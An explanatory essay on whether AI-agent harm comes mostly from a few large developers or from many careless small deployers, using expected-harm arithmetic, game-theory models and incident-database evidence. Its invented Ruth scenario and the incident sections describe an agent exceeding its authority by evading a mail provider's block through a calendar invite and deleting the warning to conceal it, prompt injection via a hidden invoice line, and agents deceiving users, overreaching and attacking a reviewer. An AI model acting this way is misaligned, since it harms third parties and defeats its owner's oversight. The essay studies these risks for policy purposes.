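# AI harm from many careless small deployers

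## Who builds, runs and is harmed by an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running commands on a computer, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, while an agent can find the receipt, fill in the form and book the courier. Amateurs could build agents early on. In 2023, small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI showed that a program wrapped around a language model was enough to make one, as Toner, Bansemer and colleagues recount in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024). Those first agents mostly got stuck, but people now give agents access to their inboxes, payment cards and company databases.

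Harm from agents could come mainly from the few large developers that train the models and run powerful agents themselves, or from the long tail of individuals and small firms who each account for a tiny share of all agent use, some of whom run their agents carelessly. The comparison depends on aggregate risk, the expected harm added up over everyone who runs agents. If a few developers account for most of it, a government can inspect them directly. If the long tail does, there are too many deployers to inspect, and prevention has to work through something that many careless people share, such as the default settings of their software, or through the banks, mail providers and websites on which their agents act.

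The best place to prevent harm may also not be where it arises. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The sample covers established products and excludes agents that hobbyists build at home, but it suggests that the agents behind thousands of separate mishaps could still depend on models from a handful of companies.

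### From the model to the victim

In an invented household, Ruth keeps the membership list of a village swimming club in her own email account, with forty families' phone numbers and the children's medical notes. She rents a small server, installs an agent on it and gives it access to her mailbox, her calendar and a payment card.

The *developer* trained the model and controls how it tends to behave. As long as Ruth's agent calls the model over the internet, the developer also sees the text of each request and can stop the model from answering.

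The *framework maintainer* publishes the software that turns the model into an agent, and so chooses defaults such as whether the agent asks before it sends an email and whether strangers can reach its control page. Strangers could reach the control pages of thousands of agents built on OpenClaw, a free framework for personal agents. Every action the agent takes passes through this software, so it is the natural place to keep a record, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, argued in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. But the record is stored on Ruth's server, and the maintainer sees little beyond download counts and bug reports.

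Ruth also wants her agent to read invoices, and finds an extension for that on an *add-on marketplace*. The marketplace controls which add-ons it lists, and can see their code or description but not what they do in her mailbox. Even a careful review can become outdated. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remotely hosted add-on can change its behaviour after users trust it, whereas one on Ruth's own machine stays at the version she installed.

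The *hosting company* that rents out the server can switch it off, but it sees only traffic and billing and usually doesn't know what the server is used for. In OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues want hosts to act as a backup, shutting down an agent when its user cannot or will not. They concede that a host would then have to know roughly which agents it is running, which would reduce its customers' privacy somewhat.

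Ruth is the *deployer*. She decides what the agent may access and what it should do, and she can see everything it has done if she opens the log. Much of the literature splits her role in two. Shavit and colleagues distinguish a "system deployer", who builds and operates the agent, from a "user", who gives it goals. Someone who installs an agent for her own errands does both jobs.

Her mail provider is the *service the agent acts on*. It can refuse a request or require a human to confirm it, but it sees only the part of the agent's activity that reaches it, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It may not know that it is dealing with an agent, since most products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* do not disclose by default that they are AI. Developers have a motive not to disclose this. Anthropic warns that if disclosure only makes agents easier to block or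 charge, agents that disclose will lose out to those that don't.

The *third parties*, here the forty families, are at the end of the chain. They control almost nothing, and they see the harm when strangers start calling. They may have no way to tell Ruth that her agent is the cause.

Each of these places between developer and victim is a control point, where someone can prevent, detect or limit harm, but the people at one point may lack the knowledge or power held at another. Users understand best what they want from an agent and what would happen if it failed, but they may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. Several parties may also be able to stop the same harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake,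 and the agent buys a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the other three, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

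Responsibility can easily settle on the person with the least expertise. Software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and this works badly when the person responsible lacks practical control. The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, but does not count a private user as a deployer. Large organisations can divide the work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, assigns tasks to leaders who set the permitted uses, product teams who build and test, security staff who look for weaknesses, and employees who report faults. It also tells organisations to settle obligations with their suppliers by contract. A small deployer, meaning an individual, hobbyist or small firm without safety or security staff, has none of this. Ruth does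 all four jobs herself and accepts her suppliers' terms without negotiating.

### What counts as careless

Carelessness means taking less care than the risk to others calls for, without wishing to do harm. American negligence law rests on a similar idea. Toner and colleagues write that people are usually negligent if they had a duty to act, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. A jury judges what was reasonable in the circumstances.

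What an agent can access matters most. Anthropic compares a model that is tricked inside a sealed-off environment with one that falls for the same trick while it has broad file access and a store of passwords. The failure is the same, but the damage is far greater in the second case. So an agent confined to one scratch folder needs little supervision, while one with access to Ruth's mailbox needs a good deal. For the same reason, switching off approval prompts is not careless in itself. People get used to clicking "yes" when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, and someone who drops the prompts but limits the agent to three harmless folders may be taking more care than someone who approves everything unread.

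Malicious use differs from carelessness in that the user intends the harm, as when a fraudster uses an agent to target pensioners. An honest accident is harm that happens even though everyone took due care. Some accidents are unavoidable because, as Shavit and colleagues acknowledge, developers cannot guarantee in advance how a model will behave in every setting. An agent may also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and then the fault lies in the model, even if its user did everything right. A less clear case is an agent that pursues the right goal by a route its user never meant to allow, without any attack, misuse or, strictly speaking, malfunction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

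These categories overlap because they describe different things. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Carelessness is not a separate category in the report, and could hardly be one, because it describes how a person handled a risk and can accompany either a malfunction or an attack.

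A single incident at Ruth's could combine malice, accident, carelessness and an agent acting on its own. A stranger maliciously sends her a fake invoice with a hidden line of text that tells any AI agent to forward the membership list, a trick that security researchers call prompt injection. The invoice add-on, which its developer tested properly, has an obscure fault and accidentally passes the hidden line to the model as if Ruth had typed it. Ruth has carelessly given the agent her entire mailbox and turned off its approval prompts because they annoyed her. When the mail provider blocks the attachment, the agent pastes the list into a calendar invitation and sends that instead, which nobody has authorised. It then deletes the provider's warning before Ruth can read it. Neither Ruth nor the stranger has asked for concealment, so if the agent is not just tidying up, it is pursuing a goal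 of its own.

Someone compiling statistics could reasonably classify that afternoon's events as a cyberattack, a software fault, user error or misbehaving AI. But Ruth's part stands out because the attack, the fault and the agent's odd behaviour would not have harmed the families if she had kept the club's list out of the agent's reach.

### A model on call and a model at home

Whether the developer could have stepped in depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, Ruth's agent sends each step of its task over the internet to the developer's computers, where the model returns the next action. The developer can therefore check requests for signs of attack, filter replies, close an account, or repair a flaw for every customer at once.

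The model's developer still sees only part of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. Anthropic sees single actions, and cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through or whether a human later reviews the output. It can follow the work from start to finish only in its own products, such as the coding agent Claude Code. A developer looking at Ruth's afternoon might see a request to create a calendar entry with a long description.

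An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If Ruth runs such a model on a computer at home, no requests reach the developer, so the developer can't see the agent or stop it. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the files once people have copied them, and that the developer cannot make users adopt an improved version. Running the agent at home also removes the hosting company from the chain, leaving the framework maintainer, the marketplace and the mail provider.

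Much of the debate about open-weight models concerns criminals who remove the safeguards. That matters less for careless use, since many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The greater problem for careless users is that nobody else monitors their systems for trouble, and they can go on running a flawed version for years after the developer has fixed it. The models' limited abilities offer little protection either, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

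Running a model at home is not careless in itself. It keeps private data off other companies' servers, which is a real advantage for something like a list of children's medical conditions. A middle option is to run an open-weight model on a rented server, where the hosting company can still shut it down. Chan and colleagues see such companies as potentially important partners in overseeing large deployments of this kind.

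### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Part of the damage from that afternoon falls on Ruth, who has to change passwords and apologize. The rest is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither run the agent nor agreed to deal with it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that the people harmed in AI incidents are often not the system's users.

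Ruth has good reason to guard against harm to herself. If she chooses to risk losing her holiday photographs rather than back them up, she bears the whole loss if the agent deletes them. She may misjudge the risk, but then she needs better information, not a stronger motive. She has less reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose that checking the agent's outgoing messages costs her £60 worth of time a year and lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. A leak would cost Ruth £500 and the forty families £200 each, or £8,000 in all. The checks then save Ruth an expected £10 a year and the families £160. The combined £170 easily justifies spending £60, but Ruth herself can expect to be £50 a year worse off if she makes the checks.

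Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm by *d*, and the harm would cost the deployer *S* and third parties *T*. The precaution is worth taking if *c* < *d*(*S* + *T*). A purely self-interested deployer takes it only if *c* < *d*(*S* + *kT*), where *k* is the share of the third parties' loss that comes back to the deployer through lawsuits, fines or lost business. When *c* falls between the two values, such a deployer skips a precaution that is worth taking. In Ruth's case, self-interest alone would lead her to check only if *k* exceeded 31 per cent.

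People are not purely self-interested, and Ruth presumably likes the families. Many precautions protect both the deployer and everyone else. The gap is widest where the deployer loses nothing, such as when an unattended agent floods a stranger's website with requests.

Evidence from much larger companies fits this reasoning. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk reports that listed companies must file with the US securities regulator, which cover whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Some privacy and discrimination incidents did appear, which the authors attribute to the victims' ability to hold the company to account.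 The study measures what companies disclose, not how much care they take, and it includes no hobbyists. Still, it shows firms with legal departments attending to harm that costs them money.

For a small deployer that return is probably weaker. A lawsuit requires a victim who can identify the agent's owner and afford a lawyer, and an owner with enough money to pay. Toner and colleagues add that liability law works poorly when many small losses add up to a large one, although class actions sometimes help. Forty families who each lost £200 would mostly change their phone numbers rather than sue.

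## When many small risks add up to more than a few large ones

The leak at Ruth's swimming club would cost £8,500 in all. To compare thousands of such losses with one disaster at a large developer, sort everyone who runs agents into groups. For each group, multiply the number of deployers (*N*), the yearly chance that any one of them causes an incident (*p*) and the harm per incident (*H*). Aggregate risk is the sum over the groups:

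*R* = *N*₁*p*₁*H*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂*H*₂ + …

The numbers in this example are invented. A million small deployers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an incident that costs $10,000. They cause about 1,000 incidents a year, and their expected harm is $10 million a year. Five large developers each have a 1-in-100 chance per year of a disaster that costs $10 billion. Their expected harm is $500 million a year, fifty times as much, although in most years no disaster happens. The small deployers' expected harm would match that only if each had a 1-in-20 chance of an incident per year, or if the average incident cost $500,000.

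Suppose a small deployer can also cause the $10 billion disaster. The two groups are then equal if each small deployer's yearly chance of causing it is 5 in 100 million.

| Invented case | Deployers | Yearly chance for each | Harm per incident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deployers, everyday incident | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Large developers, disaster | 5 | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $500 million |
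| Small deployers, same disaster | 1,000,000 | 5 in 100 million | $10 billion | $500 million |

There are 200,000 small deployers for every developer, so if each small deployer is 200,000 times less likely than a developer to cause the disaster, small deployers as a group still contribute as much risk as developers do.

If the deployers fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each deployer's chance of causing one that year and (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that none of the *N* deployers does. The result is 4.9 per cent for both the five developers and the million small deployers. Over ten years, either group has about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. If each small deployer's yearly chance were 1 in a million, the group's would be 63 per cent, and at 1 in a billion it would be 0.1 per cent. Observing a few hundred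 hobbyists would not be enough to distinguish between these two rates.

The worst harm one small deployer can cause therefore affects the total more than almost anything else. Doubling the number of small deployers doubles their risk, but raising the possible damage from $10,000 to $10 billion multiplies the harm per incident by a million. For some real risks, rare extremes are known to account for most of the expected harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that a chemical or biological attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in deaths then adds about three times as much expected harm as the one before. Those estimates come from deliberate attacks, and accidents with AI agents may follow a different curve.

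A deployer with few staff can still have wide reach. About the worst Ruth's agent can do is leak the club's list and empty her account. But a two-person firm that maintains software for forty hospitals could give its agent the passwords to all forty hospitals.

### When failures are shared

Correlated failures can concentrate harm in a few disastrous years even if no deployer becomes more accident-prone. Suppose that, once in a hundred years on average, a faulty update causes incidents at 10 per cent of the million small deployers at the same time. Each deployer still has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10,000 incident, and the expected harm is still $10 million a year. But instead of about 1,000 incidents every year, there are 100,000 about once a century, costing $1 billion, and none in other years, so a run of quiet years would be poor evidence of safety.

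Expected harm also rises if simultaneous incidents make one another worse. A bank can more easily reverse 1,000 mistaken payments spread over a year than 100,000 made in an afternoon. Small deployers' agents that fail together can do damage that none could do alone, such as by flooding the same payment network with requests. If 100,000 agents failing together could cause the $10 billion disaster, a shared fault that occurred once in twenty years would account for $500 million a year in expected harm, as much as the five developers.

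Financial regulators distinguish between the risk to one institution and the risk to the whole system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this distinction to agents and examines whether a fleet of them can exceed an institution's tolerance for loss even when each agent looks acceptable. Insurers have the same worry because they would have to pay all the claims at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 80 per cent of the market for the models underneath AI applications, so a flaw that one of them introduced by accident could quickly spread to every application built on its service. Withdrawing a popular model could also change the risks of many businesses at once.

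Agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategy, and so make the same mistakes, without any malfunction or any contact between their owners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of agents deciding when to collect or share personal data. If Ruth's agent treats it as helpful to send a membership list to anyone who asks politely, other club secretaries' agents may well do the same.

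Variety among deployers' systems may do less to prevent shared failures than one would hope. In a classic software experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked separately on the same task still made some of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents, using 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the program. Many of the versions again failed in the same places. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies shared more errors than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether this holds outside finance. If it does, spreading deployers across several developers would do little to prevent them from failing in the same ways, and the problem would grow as models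 improved. Variety could still protect people against a bad default setting or a faulty add-on, since those belong to one framework or marketplace.

### Whose care counts

How much harm one careless person does also depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually add up individual contributions to a public good, although sometimes only the smallest or largest contribution matters. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, using a city's defences as an illustration. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort or only on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter.

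Suppose ten firms share a computer system, and each gains £10 if it works. Let the chance that it works be 1 − *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort that determines reliability, and let each unit of effort cost £1. A self-interested firm will add effort only until the next unit brings it £1 of expected benefit.

With *total effort*, that point comes when 10*e*^(−*x*) = 1, at about 2.3 units, and the system works 90 per cent of the time. The ten firms together gain £100 from a working system, so they would do best with 4.6 units and 99 per cent reliability. But once the total reaches 2.3 units, no firm has a selfish reason to add more. If one firm gains slightly more than the others, it supplies all the effort and the others supply none.

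The *best shot* case gives the same figures here, since one firm's effort is enough to protect everyone.

When reliability depends on the *weakest link*, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so firms match one another. Ten identical firms can reach 90 per cent, which is the best they could do together, because all ten have to pay for every improvement. If care costs one of them £5 a unit, that firm stops at 0.7 units and the other nine have no reason to do more. Reliability then drops to 50 per cent, although 86 per cent would be best for the group.

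Varian concludes that as more people join who vary in how hard they find it to be careful, a total-effort system becomes more reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who finds it easy. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who finds it hard. The long tail of agent owners surely includes plenty of both.

Everyday harm from agents fits none of the three cases exactly. If Ruth checks her agent's messages, she protects the forty families but not the customers of the plumber next door, and the losses add up across deployers. The weakest-link case fits a disaster that any one deployer could cause, since 999,999 careful owners cannot make up for a single careless one. The best-shot case fits flaws in shared software. One researcher who finds a flaw in a popular framework can protect everyone who installs the fix, but Hirshleifer's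 analysis implies that too few people will do this work, because most of the benefit goes to others.

Careless deployers may also behave worse than these models predict. The participants Varian models all gain when the system works, but a deployer whose agent harms only strangers may not.

Varian adds that if the law makes one party pay for every failure, whoever receives the compensation has no reason to be careful. When both parties must take care, courts should instead set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay. This applies to Ruth and her mail provider, who can both prevent a leak, but less to the forty families, who could do almost nothing to prevent one.

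### Many actors and one mistake

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a much larger harm, the devastation of civilization. He asks whether some technology could make it extremely likely in a world with weak policing, weak global governance and people of widely varying motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

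Bostrom describes two vulnerabilities that involve many actors. In the first, called Type-1 or "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want destruction can cause it. He imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The less damage each incident does, the easier it must be to cause for the technology to count as Type-1. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilization probably wouldn't last long if the same five people could make a germ in that year that killed billions.

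In a Type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", a great many ordinary people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. This type is the closer match for careless deployers, because it requires only people who like money and convenience. But the hypothetical $10 million a year in harm from everyday incidents is far below his threshold for devastation. To reach it, everyday carelessness would have to cause much worse harm than leaked data and deleted files.

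Neither type covers a careless person who sets off a catastrophe alone. Type-1 requires someone who wants the destruction. Bostrom's category for accidents, Type-0, covers only bad luck that would strike even if everyone coordinated well, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. His Type-2a covers powerful states with strong reasons to strike first, which are neither numerous nor careless.

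A careless version of "easy nukes" would be a technology that could cause mass destruction through ordinary inattention. Far more people are inattentive than want to destroy a city, but most slips are harmless, while an attacker aims for the greatest damage. Carelessness is less dangerous with a bomb that someone has to assemble on purpose than with a germ that can escape through an open door. AI agents could be more like the germ, because a careless instruction can start a long series of competent actions that the owner could never have carried out.

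Harm can also come from people who think hard about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can start a project that affects everybody. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen because he expected that a few would do little harm, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

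In their model, each member's estimate of the project's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each member has a 16 per cent chance, *p*, of wrongly thinking the project good. The chance that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 50 per cent for four members and 97 per cent for twenty. The risk grows even though the members' estimates are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

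Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often. They can share what they know, defer to a law or a majority vote, or set a higher bar for starting a project. In one version of the model, four people who cannot talk to each other do best if each acts only when the project looks good by at least one standard deviation.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among officials with access to them. They answer this objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the same objection.

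Unlike Austin's kind of optimist, careless deployers may not think about other people at all, but a similar selection effect is likely. The person who gives an agent the widest access will often be the one who most underestimates the danger, so the average user's caution is a poor guide to the riskiest installations. The curse applies more directly to whoever publishes an open-weight model or chooses a framework's defaults, because one person's optimistic judgement then affects thousands of deployers, and a mistake causes correlated failures across their systems.

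### Rival views of where the danger lies

Some people argue that safety expertise is needed wherever AI is deployed. They reason that a model is safe or unsafe only in a particular use. The same model may be harmless when it sorts holiday photographs and dangerous when it ranks patients in an emergency room. They also argue that organisations under pressure drift towards riskier habits, which only people working there can notice. Other industries offer precedents. Airlines keep their own safety staff even though the manufacturer has already tested the aircraft, and American bank regulators told banks in 2011 to check the financial models they used, including those they bought.

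This argument is persuasive for banks and hospitals, but Ruth cannot appoint an independent reviewer to challenge her decisions, so her safety expertise has to come with the product. Relying on deployers to catch harms that nobody can undo is also risky, because they may notice the problem too late.

Putting the whole burden of safety on downstream deployers can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. When a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can invest less in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. The final product may then be less safe than with no rule. The model includes only two firms and assumes that the specialist can improve the system. Because hobbyists often can't do that, there is more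 reason to want the developer to do its share.

The opposite view is that only frontier systems, the most capable of their day, can cause a catastrophe, so the few developers who build them deserve nearly all the attention. The argument holds only if a catastrophe takes many difficult steps, only frontier systems can carry them out, and only a few organisations control those systems.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) supports the first premise up to a point. It models a biological attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete. Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, but when an attack takes many steps, the culprit is still likely to be powerful. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for each powerful one, and that weak actors succeed at each step 10 per cent of the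 time and powerful ones 90 per cent. An attack that takes three steps is then more likely to come from a weak actor, but one that takes four is more likely to come from a powerful one.

Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that the many small actors make up most of the danger, and notes their caveat that one exceptionally hard step might reverse the result. According to Sandberg and Nelson's abstract, the result depends on the number of steps, and the hardest step limits people most. The model concerns deliberate attacks, but it suggests watching which steps AI agents can complete for their owners, since those steps no longer require a powerful actor.

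The second premise is also open to challenge. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harm is likely to come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. Such a system would not have to be at the frontier overall.

The third premise rests on confusing building a model with running it. Small deployers already rent frontier models. Developers have exclusive use only of models they have not yet released, and open-weight models follow within months. Nielsen (2025) thinks that many people dismiss the danger because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, and so overlook how much AI could lower the barriers to other dangerous technologies.

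In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal goes further and considers a future in which very many people could build dangerous AI themselves. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Bergal thinks this future is more likely if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organisations cannot keep their software secret. At the time, she observed that small teams were close behind large ones and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources, and that the field's openness spread knowledge quickly.

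The argument is weakest on computing power, because individuals cannot afford to train the leading models. But they can deploy a model carelessly without having trained it. If a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, people who could never have built it can run it the same day, without anyone stealing secrets. Building a safe system first might not solve the problem. Bergal describes a related scenario in which safe AGI arrives first but cannot protect the world from the unsafe versions that follow.

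In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread more like electricity than like a new species. They argue that society should build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and limit its damage, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They reason that whether an action is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so much of the protection has to come from defences such as mail filters and secure browsers.

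Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. More competition among models would help if their failures were independent, but the financial-market results give some reason to doubt that. They also acknowledge that making powerful models widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever appeared.

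"AI as Normal Technology" bases its confidence about accidents on how organisations adopt technology. It predicts that an AI system will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early. A hospital may well proceed that way, but a hobbyist can give an agent every password on the first evening, with no rule or colleague to stop them. For such people, resilience has to come from the mail provider or the bank.

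Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophes. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as with poker, and that AI catastrophes have neither. This objection applies to anyone who claims to know that a small deployer's chance of causing a disaster is 5 in 100 million. It does not affect the break-even calculation, which only works out how high that chance would have to be for small deployers to matter as much as large ones. Everyday accidents with agents are more like car accidents, because people can count them.

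## What incident records and usage data show

The Loss of Control Observatory searches social media for accidents involving AI agents, the testing organisation METR collects them from its own experiments and from developers' reports, and the AI Incident Database relies mostly on the news. These sources largely determine whose agents appear in each collection, so the raw counts cannot show whether harm comes from a few large developers or from many small deployers.

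### What users post

The Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and has funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It looks for scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the AI's developers or users want. Its count also includes behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly deleting files against its owner's orders.

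The search covered the social network X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed most of the jokes, marketing and general complaints, which left 183,420 posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the screenshots and scored each remaining post from 0 to 9.

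The score mainly reflects the strength of the evidence. A bare claim gets a 2, and a screenshot that could easily show an ordinary mistake gets a 3. A 5 means the evidence is clear and an innocent explanation is the less plausible one, though the behaviour may be minor or the transcript incomplete. A 7 means the evidence should trouble a sceptical expert. Of the 183,420 posts, 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

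Most of these incidents (516) scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. A threshold of 6 would have cut the total to 182. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two researchers and several models graded 52 posts. The researchers agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. Even a low rate matters because over 99 per cent of the posts should fail. If Claude wrongly passed one unsuitable post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes.

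Shaffer Shane and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on the total. They compared the first month of the search with the last:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The number of incidents grew much faster than discussion of them, so a general rise in discussion of AI is not enough to explain the increase. Several new agents, including OpenClaw, came out in those months. More capable models, wider use, different reporting habits and changes in how models behave could each have contributed.

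The later figures are less steady. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. July's count was nearly double June's, as the press reported, but it only returned the monthly count to about its early March level, assuming the Observatory had not changed its method in between.

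Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers who use AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases, and that most of the cases caused no significant harm. Some did affect third parties. For example, an Australian gym member's agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a morning class so that the member could have the place. The more typical losses in the first 698 incidents were deleted files and databases, which affect the deployer first.

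A search of this kind will tend to find individuals who run agents at home, because they can post screenshots whenever they like. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that employees may be bound by confidentiality, and that less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour as worth reporting. The search also misses victims such as Ruth's forty families, who would have no transcript to post because only Ruth can open the log.

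The scoring also leaves out much carelessness. Claude had instructions to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and to give lower scores to misuse by the user. If Ruth told her agent to send the membership list to the wrong address and it obeyed, the leak would not count because the agent would have done nothing misaligned or covert.

### What developers disclose

A search of developers' own documents shows nearly the opposite pattern. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, and none came from a hobbyist or a small firm. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of model capabilities, where its staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, and three from an OpenAI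 blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied the other two anonymously.

This does not show that hobbyists' agents behave better, because METR had an agent search public documents for incidents described in enough detail to grade, and hobbyists do not publish system cards. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. Anthropic accounts for seven times as many of the public cases as OpenAI, but it may simply publish more. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out of its intended limits.

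The catalogue is better evidence of what agents do than of how often they do it. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That depends on someone reading the logs, and a small deployer who never opens them would miss the same behaviour.

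### What reaches the news

The AI Incident Database is older and much broader, and agents are only part of what it covers. Anyone can submit published reports of an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and editors decide what to include. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, which had 4,743 reports attached. Tesla crashes and deepfake scams were among the typical entries. By September 2026 the database had reached entry 1697, which is listed as the case of a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners.

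The database shows little of the surge that the Observatory found. It gained 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 109 from February to April 2026, judging by the entry numbers in Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026) in the *AI Incident Roundup*. The periods do not match the Observatory's exactly, and some entries describe older events, but this 8 per cent rise is still far smaller than the Observatory's fivefold one. Journalists prefer stories that are novel or involve a death, so they will rarely report on an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes somebody's files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database.

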